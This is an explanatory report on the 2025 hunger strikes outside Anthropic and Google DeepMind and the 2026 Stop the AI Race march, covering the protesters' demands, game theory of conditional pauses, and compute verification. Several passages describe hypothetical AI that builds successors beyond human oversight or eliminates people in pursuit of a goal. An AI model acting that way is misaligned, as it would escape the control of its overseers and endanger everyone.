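# The 2025 hunger strikes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the March 2026 Stop the AI Race march

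## Background: the strikers, the companies and the call to pause AI

In September 2025 three men went on hunger strike outside the offices of two AI companies to press them to end what the men called a race towards ever more powerful AI. Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began on 1 September at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a French film-maker and former AI safety researcher, began his strike outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. The San Francisco Standard interviewed Reichstadter and Sheremet while both were still fasting (*Hunger strikers in SF and London*). Neither company responded, according to Morgan (2026), who later met Reichstadter for the online magazine UnHerd. In December Reichstadter went to jail over an alleged breach of a court order to keep away from OpenAI (Goldman, *Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026).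 Trazzi made a film about the fasts, which he announced in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*. On 21 March 2026 his group, Stop the AI Race, led between 150 and 200 people past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In its invitation to the march, the group asked the head of each company to commit publicly to a pause if every other major developer paused too (Stop The AI Race, 2026).

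| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Reichstadter leaves Stop AI, the protest group he co-founded | Morgan |
| 1 September 2025 | Reichstadter begins his fast outside Anthropic | The San Francisco Standard |
| About 6 September 2025 | Trazzi and Sheremet are fasting outside Google DeepMind | The San Francisco Standard |
| 11 September 2025 | Trazzi announces that he has stopped, after fainting; the other two continue | The San Francisco Standard |
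| About 30 September 2025 | Reichstadter ends his fast after 30 days | Morgan |
| November 2025 | OpenAI locks down its offices after a warning about Stop AI's other co-founder, Sam Kirchner | Morgan |
| Early December 2025 | Reichstadter enters San Francisco County Jail | Goldman |
| Some months after the fasts | Trazzi releases a 22-minute documentary about them | *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* |
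| January 2026 | At Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says he would be open to a conditional pause, by the organisers' account | Stop The AI Race |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous, by the organisers' account | Stop The AI Race |
| 21 March 2026 | Marchers walk from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI | Stop The AI Race |

### AGI, superintelligence and the risk of extinction

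Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that equals or surpasses people at most mental work. The definition is loose, and the people in this dispute do not all use the term in the same way. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, a Business Insider essay based on a conversation on the fourth day of his fast, Trazzi took AGI to mean AI that can do any economically valuable task a human can. He thought the leading models of 2025 were already approaching it. Stop AI's written proposal defines AGI more strictly, as an AI more intelligent and more productive than any one human in every domain. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

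A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and only a handful of companies build them. A promise to stop developing frontier models would therefore have covered different systems in 2023 and in 2026. This may be why both of the main protest groups set a fixed threshold in their detailed proposals, at roughly the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

The case for a risk of extinction depends heavily on the automation of AI research. Trazzi accepted that the models of 2025 could not directly cause a catastrophe. He feared a later system that could build more and more powerful successors without human oversight, and he thought it more likely than not that AI would reach that stage before 2030. The actions of such a system would depend on its goals. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Morgan retells, a powerful AI is instructed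 only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could get rid of people without malice if its goal left them out and it had enough power to pursue that goal.

Stop AI also argues that nobody should build an AGI, because no experiment could show that it will never come to want something fatal to humanity. That premise is hard to dispute, but it supports the conclusion less than the group thinks, since no experiment can prove any technology permanently safe. People still disagree widely about how much assurance to demand when everyone could die.

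Campaigners also worry about dangers other than AI with the wrong goals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also list geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, and they propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict large training runs and dangerous research. Trazzi's example of misuse was an AI vastly better than any human at engineering viruses. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry's claims, allowed that a future AI might be dangerous because it "outfoxes the humans", but denied that AI had got there yet (quoted in Zhou, 2025, *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*).

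### The letter and the statement of 2023

Company heads had said much of this before the hunger strikes. Zhou quotes OpenAI's February 2023 statement that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". The following month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts, including Elon Musk. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

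Some of the people most worried about AI thought the letter was too mild. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI risk, wrote in TIME on 29 March 2023 that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that he had not signed because the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The companies did not pause. Musk went on to run a frontier developer, xAI, and three years after signing he was one of the three chief executives whom the San Francisco marchers asked for a commitment.

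The second text, from May 2023, was a much shorter statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, gathered the signatures. The statement appeared weeks after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google to speak about the dangers. Hassabis signed, as did Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The statement contained no request that anyone stop or slow down, which probably made it easier for competitors to sign together.

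The strikers cared at least as much about who had signed the statement as about what it said. Reichstadter complained to The San Francisco Standard that Anthropic was building technology "that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk", and Sheremet quoted the statement, with Hassabis's name, when he announced his own fast. Signing it does not necessarily make an executive a hypocrite, since he can believe both that the danger is real and that his own company will handle it better than a rival would. But he can hardly dismiss a protester outside his office as a crank for believing in the same danger, and the strikers made full use of that.

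### PauseAI and Stop AI

The protest group PauseAI took its name from the open letter. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. By its own count, PauseAI has run on about $600,000 since 2023 and has an organised presence in more than 15 countries.

PauseAI says on its values page that it wants to halt frontier AI development worldwide "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty, to be signed by every UN member state, under which an international agency modelled on the IAEA, the nuclear watchdog, would have to approve large training runs and model releases. Developers could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. The group counts a model as more powerful if it has over 10¹² parameters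 (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if its expected abilities exceed GPT-4's. PauseAI grants that making such systems safe may be impossible, so the pause could be permanent. Both the plan and Trazzi's demand to DeepMind rest on the reasoning that nobody can expect a company or a country to give up its competitive advantage for long while the others carry on.

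Stop AI wants the ban to be permanent from the start. In its proposal, the group calls on governments to destroy existing general-purpose models, disband companies that exist only to make them, and track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. It starts from the same figure of 10²⁵ operations but then argues for a cap of 10¹², ten trillion times lower. It accepts that a rapid phase-out might bring infrastructure down, arguing that extinction would be worse. The lower figure looks like a mistake. The group justifies it by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but confuses the number of operations a computer performs per second with the total number used in training. Taken literally, the cap would outlaw neural networks that an ordinary laptop can train in seconds.

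The two groups split over method, however, not over the length of the ban. PauseAI's code for protesters requires everyone who takes part to be nonviolent and obey the law. Reichstadter and Kirchner, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted to break the law peacefully. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, head of the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman. (PauseAI has since broken with Elmore's organisation in a dispute over her public attacks on the character of people who work on AI.) The two men launched Stop AI in 2024, and its members began blocking office entrances and chaining doors shut.

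Their idea of how the protests would bring about a ban came from research on revolutions. Stop AI cites a study by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, according to which peaceful movements that draw in 3.5% of a population have a very high rate of success against tyrannical governments. In the United States that would be about twelve million people. Evidence about the fall of governments is a weak basis for predicting what would make a government ban a technology. The group partly concedes this by saying that the figure is only meant to show the power of peaceful protest, but it still adopts the figure as its target.

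Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* contrasts both groups with ControlAI, which holds no demonstrations and has persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on extinction risk. A hunger strike falls somewhere between these approaches. Refusing food on a public pavement is not in itself a crime, and PauseAI's code does not forbid it, but it belongs to the tradition of civil resistance that Reichstadter had learned while campaigning for other causes.

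### The three strikers and their targets

Reichstadter, a father of two, ran a jewellery business in Florida before he devoted himself to protest. In April 2022 he fasted for about two weeks outside the office of Miami-Dade County Mayor Daniella Levine Cava to demand that she declare a climate emergency. The San Francisco Standard reports that the fast lasted 14 days; Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) reports 15 and adds that he felt he could have continued. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., to protest the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. When he began his hunger strike at Anthropic, he therefore had some experience of long fasts and firmly believed that such protests work.

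He told Morgan that he had worried about AI since college, and that the worry became concrete when ChatGPT launched at the end of 2022. Accounts differ on when he moved to San Francisco. Zhou says 2022, while Morgan says he first came in 2024, after meeting Kirchner through PauseAI. The later date fits better with ChatGPT's launch so late in 2022 and with the founding of Stop AI. In February 2025 police arrested him and two other Stop AI protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. He expected to stand trial that September, in the middle of his fast, but was still waiting for a trial the following February.

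When he began his hunger strike outside Anthropic, he no longer belonged to the group. Morgan writes that he left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI announced in April 2026 that it had removed him. The two accounts may describe the same dispute from different sides. Press reports that called him the founder of Stop AI were accurate but could give the impression that the group was running the hunger strike.

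Trazzi, a 29-year-old from Saint-Cloud, near Paris, had studied computer science and AI in order to work on safety. He then did research at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in April 2024. He also worked as a software engineer before turning to media, where he made a podcast on AI safety, short videos for TikTok and YouTube, and a documentary about AI policy in the United States. He presented his fast as support for Reichstadter, whom he named before making his own request in his opening statement, reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025). Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join Trazzi and took up the same demand.

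Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI executives founded in 2021, develops the Claude models and says it emphasises safety research alongside its commercial products. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is based in London and led by Hassabis. A commenter under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, probably Trazzi, argued that Anthropic's reputation for caution made it the better target, because many of its employees cared about safety and would argue among themselves, and because Amodei would look inconsistent if he ignored a warning he had himself given. The commenter also argued that OpenAI would have removed a protester sooner, after the earlier blockades. The comment was posted after Reichstadter had begun his strike, so it is better evidence of why others followed him than of why he chose Anthropic.

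## Deciding what to demand

Reichstadter and Trazzi both picked companies whose heads had acknowledged the danger, but their demands differed. Reichstadter told Anthropic to stop immediately, whatever its rivals did. Trazzi wanted Hassabis to say publicly what Google DeepMind would do if everyone else stopped.

### The wording of the demands

In the public statement that opened his fast, Reichstadter called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and repair the harm they had already caused. He also told them to do everything in their power to end the race towards more powerful AI, and to make sure the public knew how urgent the danger was. He cited both the harm people were already doing with AI and the catastrophe he feared. He attached no conditions to his demands and did not specify which of the company's activities had to stop.

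Reichstadter asked for much less in his letter to Amodei. According to The San Francisco Standard, he handed it to a security guard in Anthropic's lobby on the first day, requesting a meeting about the technology's dangers, and he planned to fast until Amodei agreed to meet him. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* quotes him linking the two demands by saying that if Amodei would not stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face". He could hardly have expected Anthropic to give up its main business because of one man's fast, and a meeting offered both sides a way to end the standoff. But a meeting would not in itself have slowed AI development, and a journalist could fairly report the fast as an attempt either to shut the company or to get an appointment.

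When Trazzi began his own fast, he reused much of Reichstadter's statement, some of it word for word, but left out the passages on present harm and the call for an immediate stop. In the text that Remmelt reposted, he added what he called a more concrete request. He wanted Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind "will halt the development of frontier AI models" if every other major developer, including Chinese companies, agreed to halt too.

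By the fourth day the wording of the demand had changed. In his Business Insider essay, Trazzi asked Hassabis to commit "not to release another frontier model" if the other leading companies agreed to the same. A halt to releases would not have addressed Trazzi's greatest fear, the automation of AI research, because a company could still train stronger models and use them in-house to speed up its own research. The essay was edited from a conversation, so he may not have chosen the word "release" deliberately. When he defended his demand online during the fast, he quoted the version about development.

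For the March 2026 march, the organisers kept the word "development" in their demand, which they addressed to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In an early version of the invitation, from about February, Stop The AI Race defined a pause in principle as a commitment to stop developing frontier models if every other laboratory in the world "credibly does the same", with independent auditors to ensure compliance. In a later version, the group dropped both "credibly" and the auditors, and wrote that "every CEO must publicly commit" to pausing if every other laboratory did. The group had restored "credibly" by July, when the novelist Robin Sloan joined another of its marches and copied out the demand. Sloan (2026) praised the demand's "simplicity and clarity" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*.

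| Date | Addressed to | Action demanded | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Anthropic's managers, directors and employees | Stop at once, repair the harm, work to end the race, warn the public | None |
| September 2025 | Amodei | Meet Reichstadter, and explain himself if Anthropic will not stop | None |
| September 2025 | Hassabis | State publicly that DeepMind will halt frontier development | All other major companies agree to halt |
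| About February 2026 | Altman, Amodei and Musk | Commit publicly to stop developing frontier models | Every other laboratory in the world credibly does the same, under independent audit |
| March 2026 | Altman, Amodei and Musk | Commit publicly to pause frontier development | Every other laboratory does the same |
| July 2026 | The head of every major laboratory | Commit publicly to pause frontier development | Every other major laboratory in the world credibly does the same |

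The word "credibly" fixes a problem with Trazzi's original request to Hassabis. His condition in 2025 was that the other companies *agree* to halt. Read literally, DeepMind would have had to stop as soon as its rivals signed an agreement, whether or not they kept to it. The words "every other laboratory in the world" create the opposite problem, because one small company could release all the others from their promise by refusing to halt. The July version avoids this by adding the word "major", although somebody would still have to decide which companies are major.

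None of the versions specified how long the pause would last or which models it would cover. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a May 2026 proposal for an employee pledge, at least marks its open terms explicitly. Signatories would stop work on advancing AI for at least K months once at least N employees of each frontier laboratory had signed. The vagueness was probably an advantage for a statement of principle. Sloan admired the demand because it was an objective the companies could conceivably meet, and a chief executive can agree to one sentence far more easily than to a draft treaty, though he can also agree without committing to much.

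### The logic of a conditional pause

Reichstadter's demand amounted to a unilateral halt, and the usual reply is that if one company stops, its rivals will carry on and may build the dangerous system anyway. How much ground a company loses by halting alone depends on its lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that stops while a rival six months behind continues. In the model, the rival takes twelve months to catch up, because it had been learning much of what it knew from the leader and now has less and less to learn. The figures come from an assumed scenario, but they suggest that a clear leader could stop for a while without losing first place. Anthropic had no clear lead in September 2025, when OpenAI and Google were at about its level. Reichstadter could still make the moral argument that, whatever effect a halt would have, a company should not endanger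 people's lives merely because others would do so in its place.

Trazzi avoided the problem by making the promise conditional. A company that promises to stop only if all its rivals stop loses nothing by promising, and once every company has made the promise, they can all stop together. *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme from the period of GPT-4, proposed a different trigger. All frontier developers would pause certain work whenever one of them discovered sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model, and would resume after analysing those capabilities. Trazzi's condition concerned only what the rivals did, so the companies could have met it without first agreeing that any existing model was dangerous.

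A small example with invented numbers shows when such promises would hold. Two laboratories each choose whether to pause or continue, and each gets a score, with higher scores being better. Each gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both continue, while a laboratory that pauses alone gets 0. Whether the promises hold then depends on how much a laboratory gets by continuing alone.

Suppose a laboratory that continues while its rival pauses gets 2, perhaps because winning the race still carries a serious risk of disaster. Each laboratory then does best by doing whatever it expects its rival to do, since 3 beats 2 if the rival pauses and 1 beats 0 if the rival continues. Neither wants to cheat, but each may fear being the only one to stop. If a laboratory thinks its rival will pause with probability *q*, it can expect 3*q* from pausing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from continuing, so it should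 pause only if *q* is greater than one half. Conditional promises remove that risk, and once both laboratories have made them, both do best by keeping them.

Now suppose that continuing alone brings 4. Each laboratory then does better by continuing, whatever the other does, and gains 1 by breaking a promise to pause. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that name for the companies' position. Promises then need enforcement. If the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *F*, a laboratory that cheats can expect 4 − *pF*, which is less than 3 only if *pF* is greater than 1. With an even chance of detection the penalty must exceed 2, and with a one-in-ten chance it must exceed 10.

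The penalty need not be a fine. If the honest laboratory discovers the cheating early enough to resume work and bring the cheat's payoff back to 1, the cheat loses 3, and any chance of detection above one in three is enough to deter cheating. Discovery after the cheat has won the race carries almost no penalty.

People who study the race disagree about which of the two cases is more accurate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes work by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, who argue that the contest between states is a trust dilemma, like the case in which continuing alone brings 2. They think a race makes war between great powers and loss of control over AI so much more likely that restraint is in each state's own interest. The paper's own model also accounts for who is ahead. A front-runner may be able to pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners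 to catch up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a more exact answer for two firms that care only about profit. In its model, whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. The firms race when this risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. In between, either racing or restraint can persist. Restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms also took into account the harm to everyone else.

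The 2023 statement therefore mattered to the logic of the demand as well as its rhetoric. A chief executive who believes that AI might kill everyone has less reason to value being the only one to continue highly. But if he also believes that his own company would handle superintelligence safely, he might still put that value at 4, and conditional promises would not be enough to keep him from continuing.

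Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is another reason to prefer "development" to "release" in the demand, since a pause on releases alone would still allow the progress that rivals find hardest to see.

### Asking companies or asking governments

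Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate who opposed the hunger strikes, thought Trazzi was asking for the wrong thing. In an online exchange with Trazzi during the fast, Samin wrote that it was "vanishingly unlikely" that all the other major companies would agree to stop unless the US government told them to. He thought a statement by Hassabis would help show DeepMind's position, but the commitment would never take effect. He suggested asking the companies to ask the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same.

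Another participant, also sceptical of the fasts, replied that this was the point of the demand. Because the other companies would not agree, they said, DeepMind could accept it while giving up little or nothing, and its acceptance would be a major publicity win for people who wanted a pause. Samin repeated that the promise would do nothing in practice without government intervention. Trazzi defended the demand by saying that the statement was reasonable for Hassabis to make, given what Hassabis had already said publicly about safety. Trazzi's letter to Hassabis also named an agreement between governments as the next step, so he and Samin agreed on the campaign's eventual goal.

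The reply about how easy the promise is to make is right about publicity, but that ease weakens the promise as evidence. If Hassabis could make the statement without risk because he expected never to have to honour it, others would learn little from it about whether DeepMind would stop. Its value would grow as more companies joined, because the condition would be closer to being met and each new signatory would run a greater risk of having to keep its word. This is a reason to put the demand to every major company, as the organisers did in 2026.

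Samin's alternative is also closer to Trazzi's demand than it appears from their argument. A company that asks the government to stop everyone has in effect agreed to stop if everyone else does. It has also agreed to lobby for that outcome. This might do more good, but it would be harder to get Hassabis to agree to it by sitting outside his office.

Events in 2026 mostly supported Samin's view that governments were needed. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies urged Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, as Axios reported, and Hassabis, interviewed in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), proposed a US-led watchdog with the power to coordinate a slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold everyone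 to the same rules at the same time. Samin had recommended much the same ten months earlier. The conditional promise could still be useful, because a public statement of willingness to stop could serve as an early step to build confidence and transparency. Scher and colleagues, whose own proposal is a full treaty, favour starting with such steps, partly because countries can take them before the political will for a treaty exists.

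### Checking a pause by limiting computing power

Trazzi proposed limiting computing power to make a pause enforceable. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Inspectors can count these chips and visit the buildings that house them, but they have no comparable way of monitoring research ideas.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined whether such limits could work. They divided the job into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They expect the first two to be feasible, because inspectors can switch off a monitored site if all else fails, and very few companies make the essential parts for new chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the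 most advanced lithography machines.

Hidden chips are the weak point. A site with about 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually pick out. The cooling plant of a 1,000-chip site resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. These estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would still leave something like a million unaccounted for. Their figure of 10,000 chips for what satellites can find is based on a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

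Whether satellite detection is good enough depends on where a treaty sets its limit. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, then 10,000 of them would reach PauseAI's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. A site that size is close to the smallest that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues propose a lower limit of 10²⁴, which 1,000 chips could reach in the same time. The companies that Trazzi wanted to bind are easier to check, since they train their models in enormous data centres whose locations are mostly public.

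A company that had paused could go on serving its existing models to customers, so an inspector who knew where its data centres were would still need to tell that work from secret training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to do this from a site's electricity use, without trusting the operator. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, found that power readings alone set only a weak limit on the total amount of hidden computing, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can also rerun the work the operator has declared.

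Limits on computing power would cover only part of the halt that Trazzi demanded. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI even under a cap lower than the amount of computing that developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues therefore combine their cap with restrictions on research. Inspectors would find these restrictions harder to enforce than limits on chips, but it would help them that researchers need computing power to test their ideas and that few people can currently advance the frontier (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026, discusses both). The scarcity of human experts will help less if AI takes over much of the research.

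Anthropic has treated verification as the main obstacle to a pause. In a 2026 post that Sloan quotes, its research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But in a passage that the Council on Foreign Relations quotes, Anthropic also warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that past verification regimes took decades to build. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* treats the obstacle as political, questioning whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. The political and technical problems are linked, because better inspection reduces how much the two governments need to trust each other.

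The remaining difficulty is that a pause becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. In Gan's model, two countries can sustain a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than each of them gains from cooperating. Chips continue to accumulate during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement can catch up faster, leaving the other less time to respond. At the start, the lagging country would need twelve months of secret work to reach the frozen frontier, but after two years it would need less than six. In Gan's illustrative case, the agreement becomes unsustainable after about nineteen months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost thirty-two months, while doubling the cost makes it unsustainable from the start.

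A close rival makes the task even harder. If the country behind has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of twelve, and deterring it requires about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan wrote about countries, but the leading American companies compete with similar resources and are often only months apart, so they probably resemble this case more than that of a leader with a distant follower.

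## Carrying out the fasts in San Francisco and London

Reichstadter attached no conditions to his demand and set no limit on his fast, which he ended after 30 days. The two men in London, Trazzi and Sheremet, asked for less. Trazzi stopped after seven days and Sheremet after 16. A fourth man, Samuel Shadrach, livestreamed his fast from India.

| Striker | Place | First day without food | Last day | Length |
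|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guido Reichstadter | Outside Anthropic, San Francisco | 1 September 2025 | About 30 September | 30 days |
| Michaël Trazzi | Outside Google DeepMind, London | 5 September | 11 September | 7 days |
| Denys Sheremet | Outside Google DeepMind, London | 7 September | 22 September | 16 days |
| Samuel Shadrach | Livestream from India | About 11 September | Unknown | At least 13 days |

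### Thirty days outside Anthropic

Reichstadter ate his last meal, chicken and pasta, on the evening of 31 August, according to The San Francisco Standard. He then protested daily outside Anthropic's headquarters at 500 Howard Street, in the South of Market district. RealClearBooks' *Inside the AI Resistance* (2026) describes him sitting alone on a folding chair beside a chalkboard that read "Hunger Strike Day 1, Anthropic: Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" He said he had chosen such an extreme protest because the AI companies were "running into a minefield".

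The day count on his sign was lower than the number of days he had gone without food, and press reports differ for the same reason. He had eaten nothing since 31 August, but some reports count from 2 September. Zhou met him on 10 September and called it the ninth day of the protest, and Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week* gives Tuesday 9 September as the eighth. Business Insider counted from his last meal and reported a full week without food on Sunday 7 September.

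The sign most likely counted days of protest outside the building. Reichstadter told Business Insider that he delivered his letter to Amodei on the first day of the protest, and he told Zhou that he delivered it on 2 September. The day before was Labor Day, a public holiday, when few Anthropic employees would have been there. The San Francisco Standard and RealClearBooks both place him outside the building on 1 September, but they may have confused the start of the fast with the start of the vigil. The discrepancy is only a day, and it does not suggest that he exaggerated, since the sign if anything showed fewer days than he had gone without food.

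Business Insider also reported that he had delivered the letter to Amodei's desk. The San Francisco Standard reported that he left it with the lobby guard, which is more plausible because he was protesting outside the building. Neither report establishes that Amodei read it.

After a week of fasting, Reichstadter told Business Insider that he was "feeling good". Two days later he sat hunched on the seat of a wheeled walking frame, drinking a bottle of water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him. By Friday 12 September he had surrounded himself with signs warning of the dangers of AI, and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist, had come to keep him company. They had met about three months earlier at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies, outside an air force base north-east of the city. She was worried about jobs, privacy and data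 centres' energy use as well as extinction, and was thinking of starting her own fast.

He said in *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, an interview that Shadrach recorded, that he had spoken to hundreds or thousands of people on the street, and that many immediately told him AI would end up killing everyone. People who stop to talk to an activist about AI are not a representative sample of San Francisco, but the conversations seem to have encouraged him. He also gave a more personal reason for continuing, saying that he could not live with himself if he did not do everything in his power to ensure "there's a world for my children".

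Reichstadter ended his fast around 30 September without getting his meeting with Amodei. Morgan puts its length at 30 days, which fits a count from 1 September. By that figure, it was about twice as long as his 2022 fast in Miami.

### Two fasts outside Google DeepMind

Trazzi began fasting on 5 September, according to the Indian news report *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*, published by ThePrint. He sat outside DeepMind's offices in Pancras Square, near King's Cross station, with a sign showing the day of the strike and a call for DeepMind to "stop the AI race". In his essay, Trazzi wrote that he chose to fast because he saw a mismatch between the gravity of the danger and what people were doing about it. He said the hunger strike was "about aligning actions with beliefs".

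In an online discussion during the fast, he wrote that he was watching his health, that medics at King's Cross were willing to help quickly in an emergency, and that he considered strikes of the length reached so far relatively safe, though he was happy to be proven wrong. On Thursday 11 September, his seventh day without food, he announced on X that he had stopped on the recommendation of two doctors after a fainting episode.

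Sheremet stayed, having said at the outset that he would remain for one to three weeks unless Google acted, so his fast had an upper limit, unlike Reichstadter's. Associated Press footage notes, reproduced in *Reading Guide & Coverage Overview*, give 20 September as his 14th day, which puts his first day at 7 September and his 16th at 22 September. ThePrint also reports that he fasted for 16 days but says he finished on 23 September. London is four and a half hours behind India in September, so an announcement made there late on the 22nd would have reached an Indian reporter on the 23rd.

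Trazzi's fast lasted seven days. He announced its end on the day he stopped, The San Francisco Standard reported it that weekend, and The Verge also gives seven days. Some reports call the fast "multi-week", and a Decrypt article calls it both "multi-week" and "week-long". The longer figure probably comes from confusing Trazzi's fast with the whole protest. Someone was fasting outside DeepMind for 18 days, from 5 to 22 September, but only Sheremet fasted for the last 11.

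Later publicity made this confusion more likely. Mox, a San Francisco venue, invited people to the premiere of Trazzi's documentary in January 2026 and described all three men's hunger strikes as a single protest that "lasted more than 30 days". Only Reichstadter fasted for about that long. A reader who knew Trazzi as the film's director and public face could easily have thought he had fasted for the full month.

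In UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025), published during Donald Trump's state visit to Britain in mid-September, a columnist joked that the man outside DeepMind had "got peckish and gone home for a snack". But Sheremet was still sitting there, well into his second week without food.

### A livestream from India

Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru who had graduated from the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi in 2023, broadcast his fast on YouTube. ThePrint also calls him a graduate of the University of California, Berkeley, but the only study there it describes is an AI safety programme he completed under the researcher Dan Hendrycks. He told ThePrint that he feared losing control of a superintelligence, but also that "a handful of AI CEOs" might keep control of it and rule the world.

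Shadrach was fasting partly because he was impatient with other people in the field. In *Samuel Shadrach interviewed*, recorded on his eighth day, he complained that AI had become far more capable in two years while the same people went on making "the same boring speeches" about safety. He had begun to feel that humanity's fate might depend on whether he did something himself, and he described that responsibility as almost overwhelming.

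In a post titled *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, Shadrach called for the United States and China to agree on a treaty pausing further AI research. He said he would fast for at least 18 days but not to the death. He might consider fasting until he died if superintelligence were more likely than not to arrive within a year. He was not fasting outside a laboratory because he lacked a visa and money, and he estimated that solving both problems would cost $20,000.

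A reader asked how the fast could put pressure on anyone when the striker had promised to survive it. Shadrach replied that he wanted to reach the wider public as well as the labs, and that his life was already clearly worse because of the fast. The objection has some force against a fast meant to compel a company, but Shadrach said openly that he was seeking attention instead. At first he got little of the kind of attention he wanted, since most comments on his channel came from people worried about his health.

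His dates are harder to establish than the others'. ThePrint reported that he was on day 13 when Reichstadter was on day 23, so he began about ten days after Reichstadter, on or near the day Trazzi stopped. His minimum of 18 days would have ended around 28 September. He was still fasting on a Friday late that month, probably the 26th, when he posted that nutrient deficiencies were "probably wrecking me". It is uncertain whether he completed the 18 days.

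### How far the strikers worked together

Reichstadter started alone and still appeared to be alone on the third day (Wilkins, *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters*). By the ninth day, the two men in London had joined in. Reichstadter said then that nobody had coordinated the fasts in advance, though he welcomed all the help he could get (Wilkins, *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*).

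The other evidence supports him. In his opening statement, which Remmelt reposted on 6 September, Trazzi declared support for a strike already under way, and the wording he borrowed from Reichstadter was public by then. He later wrote that he would probably not have been outside DeepMind without Reichstadter's example. If the men had planned a joint action, they would presumably have agreed on one demand and the same starting date.

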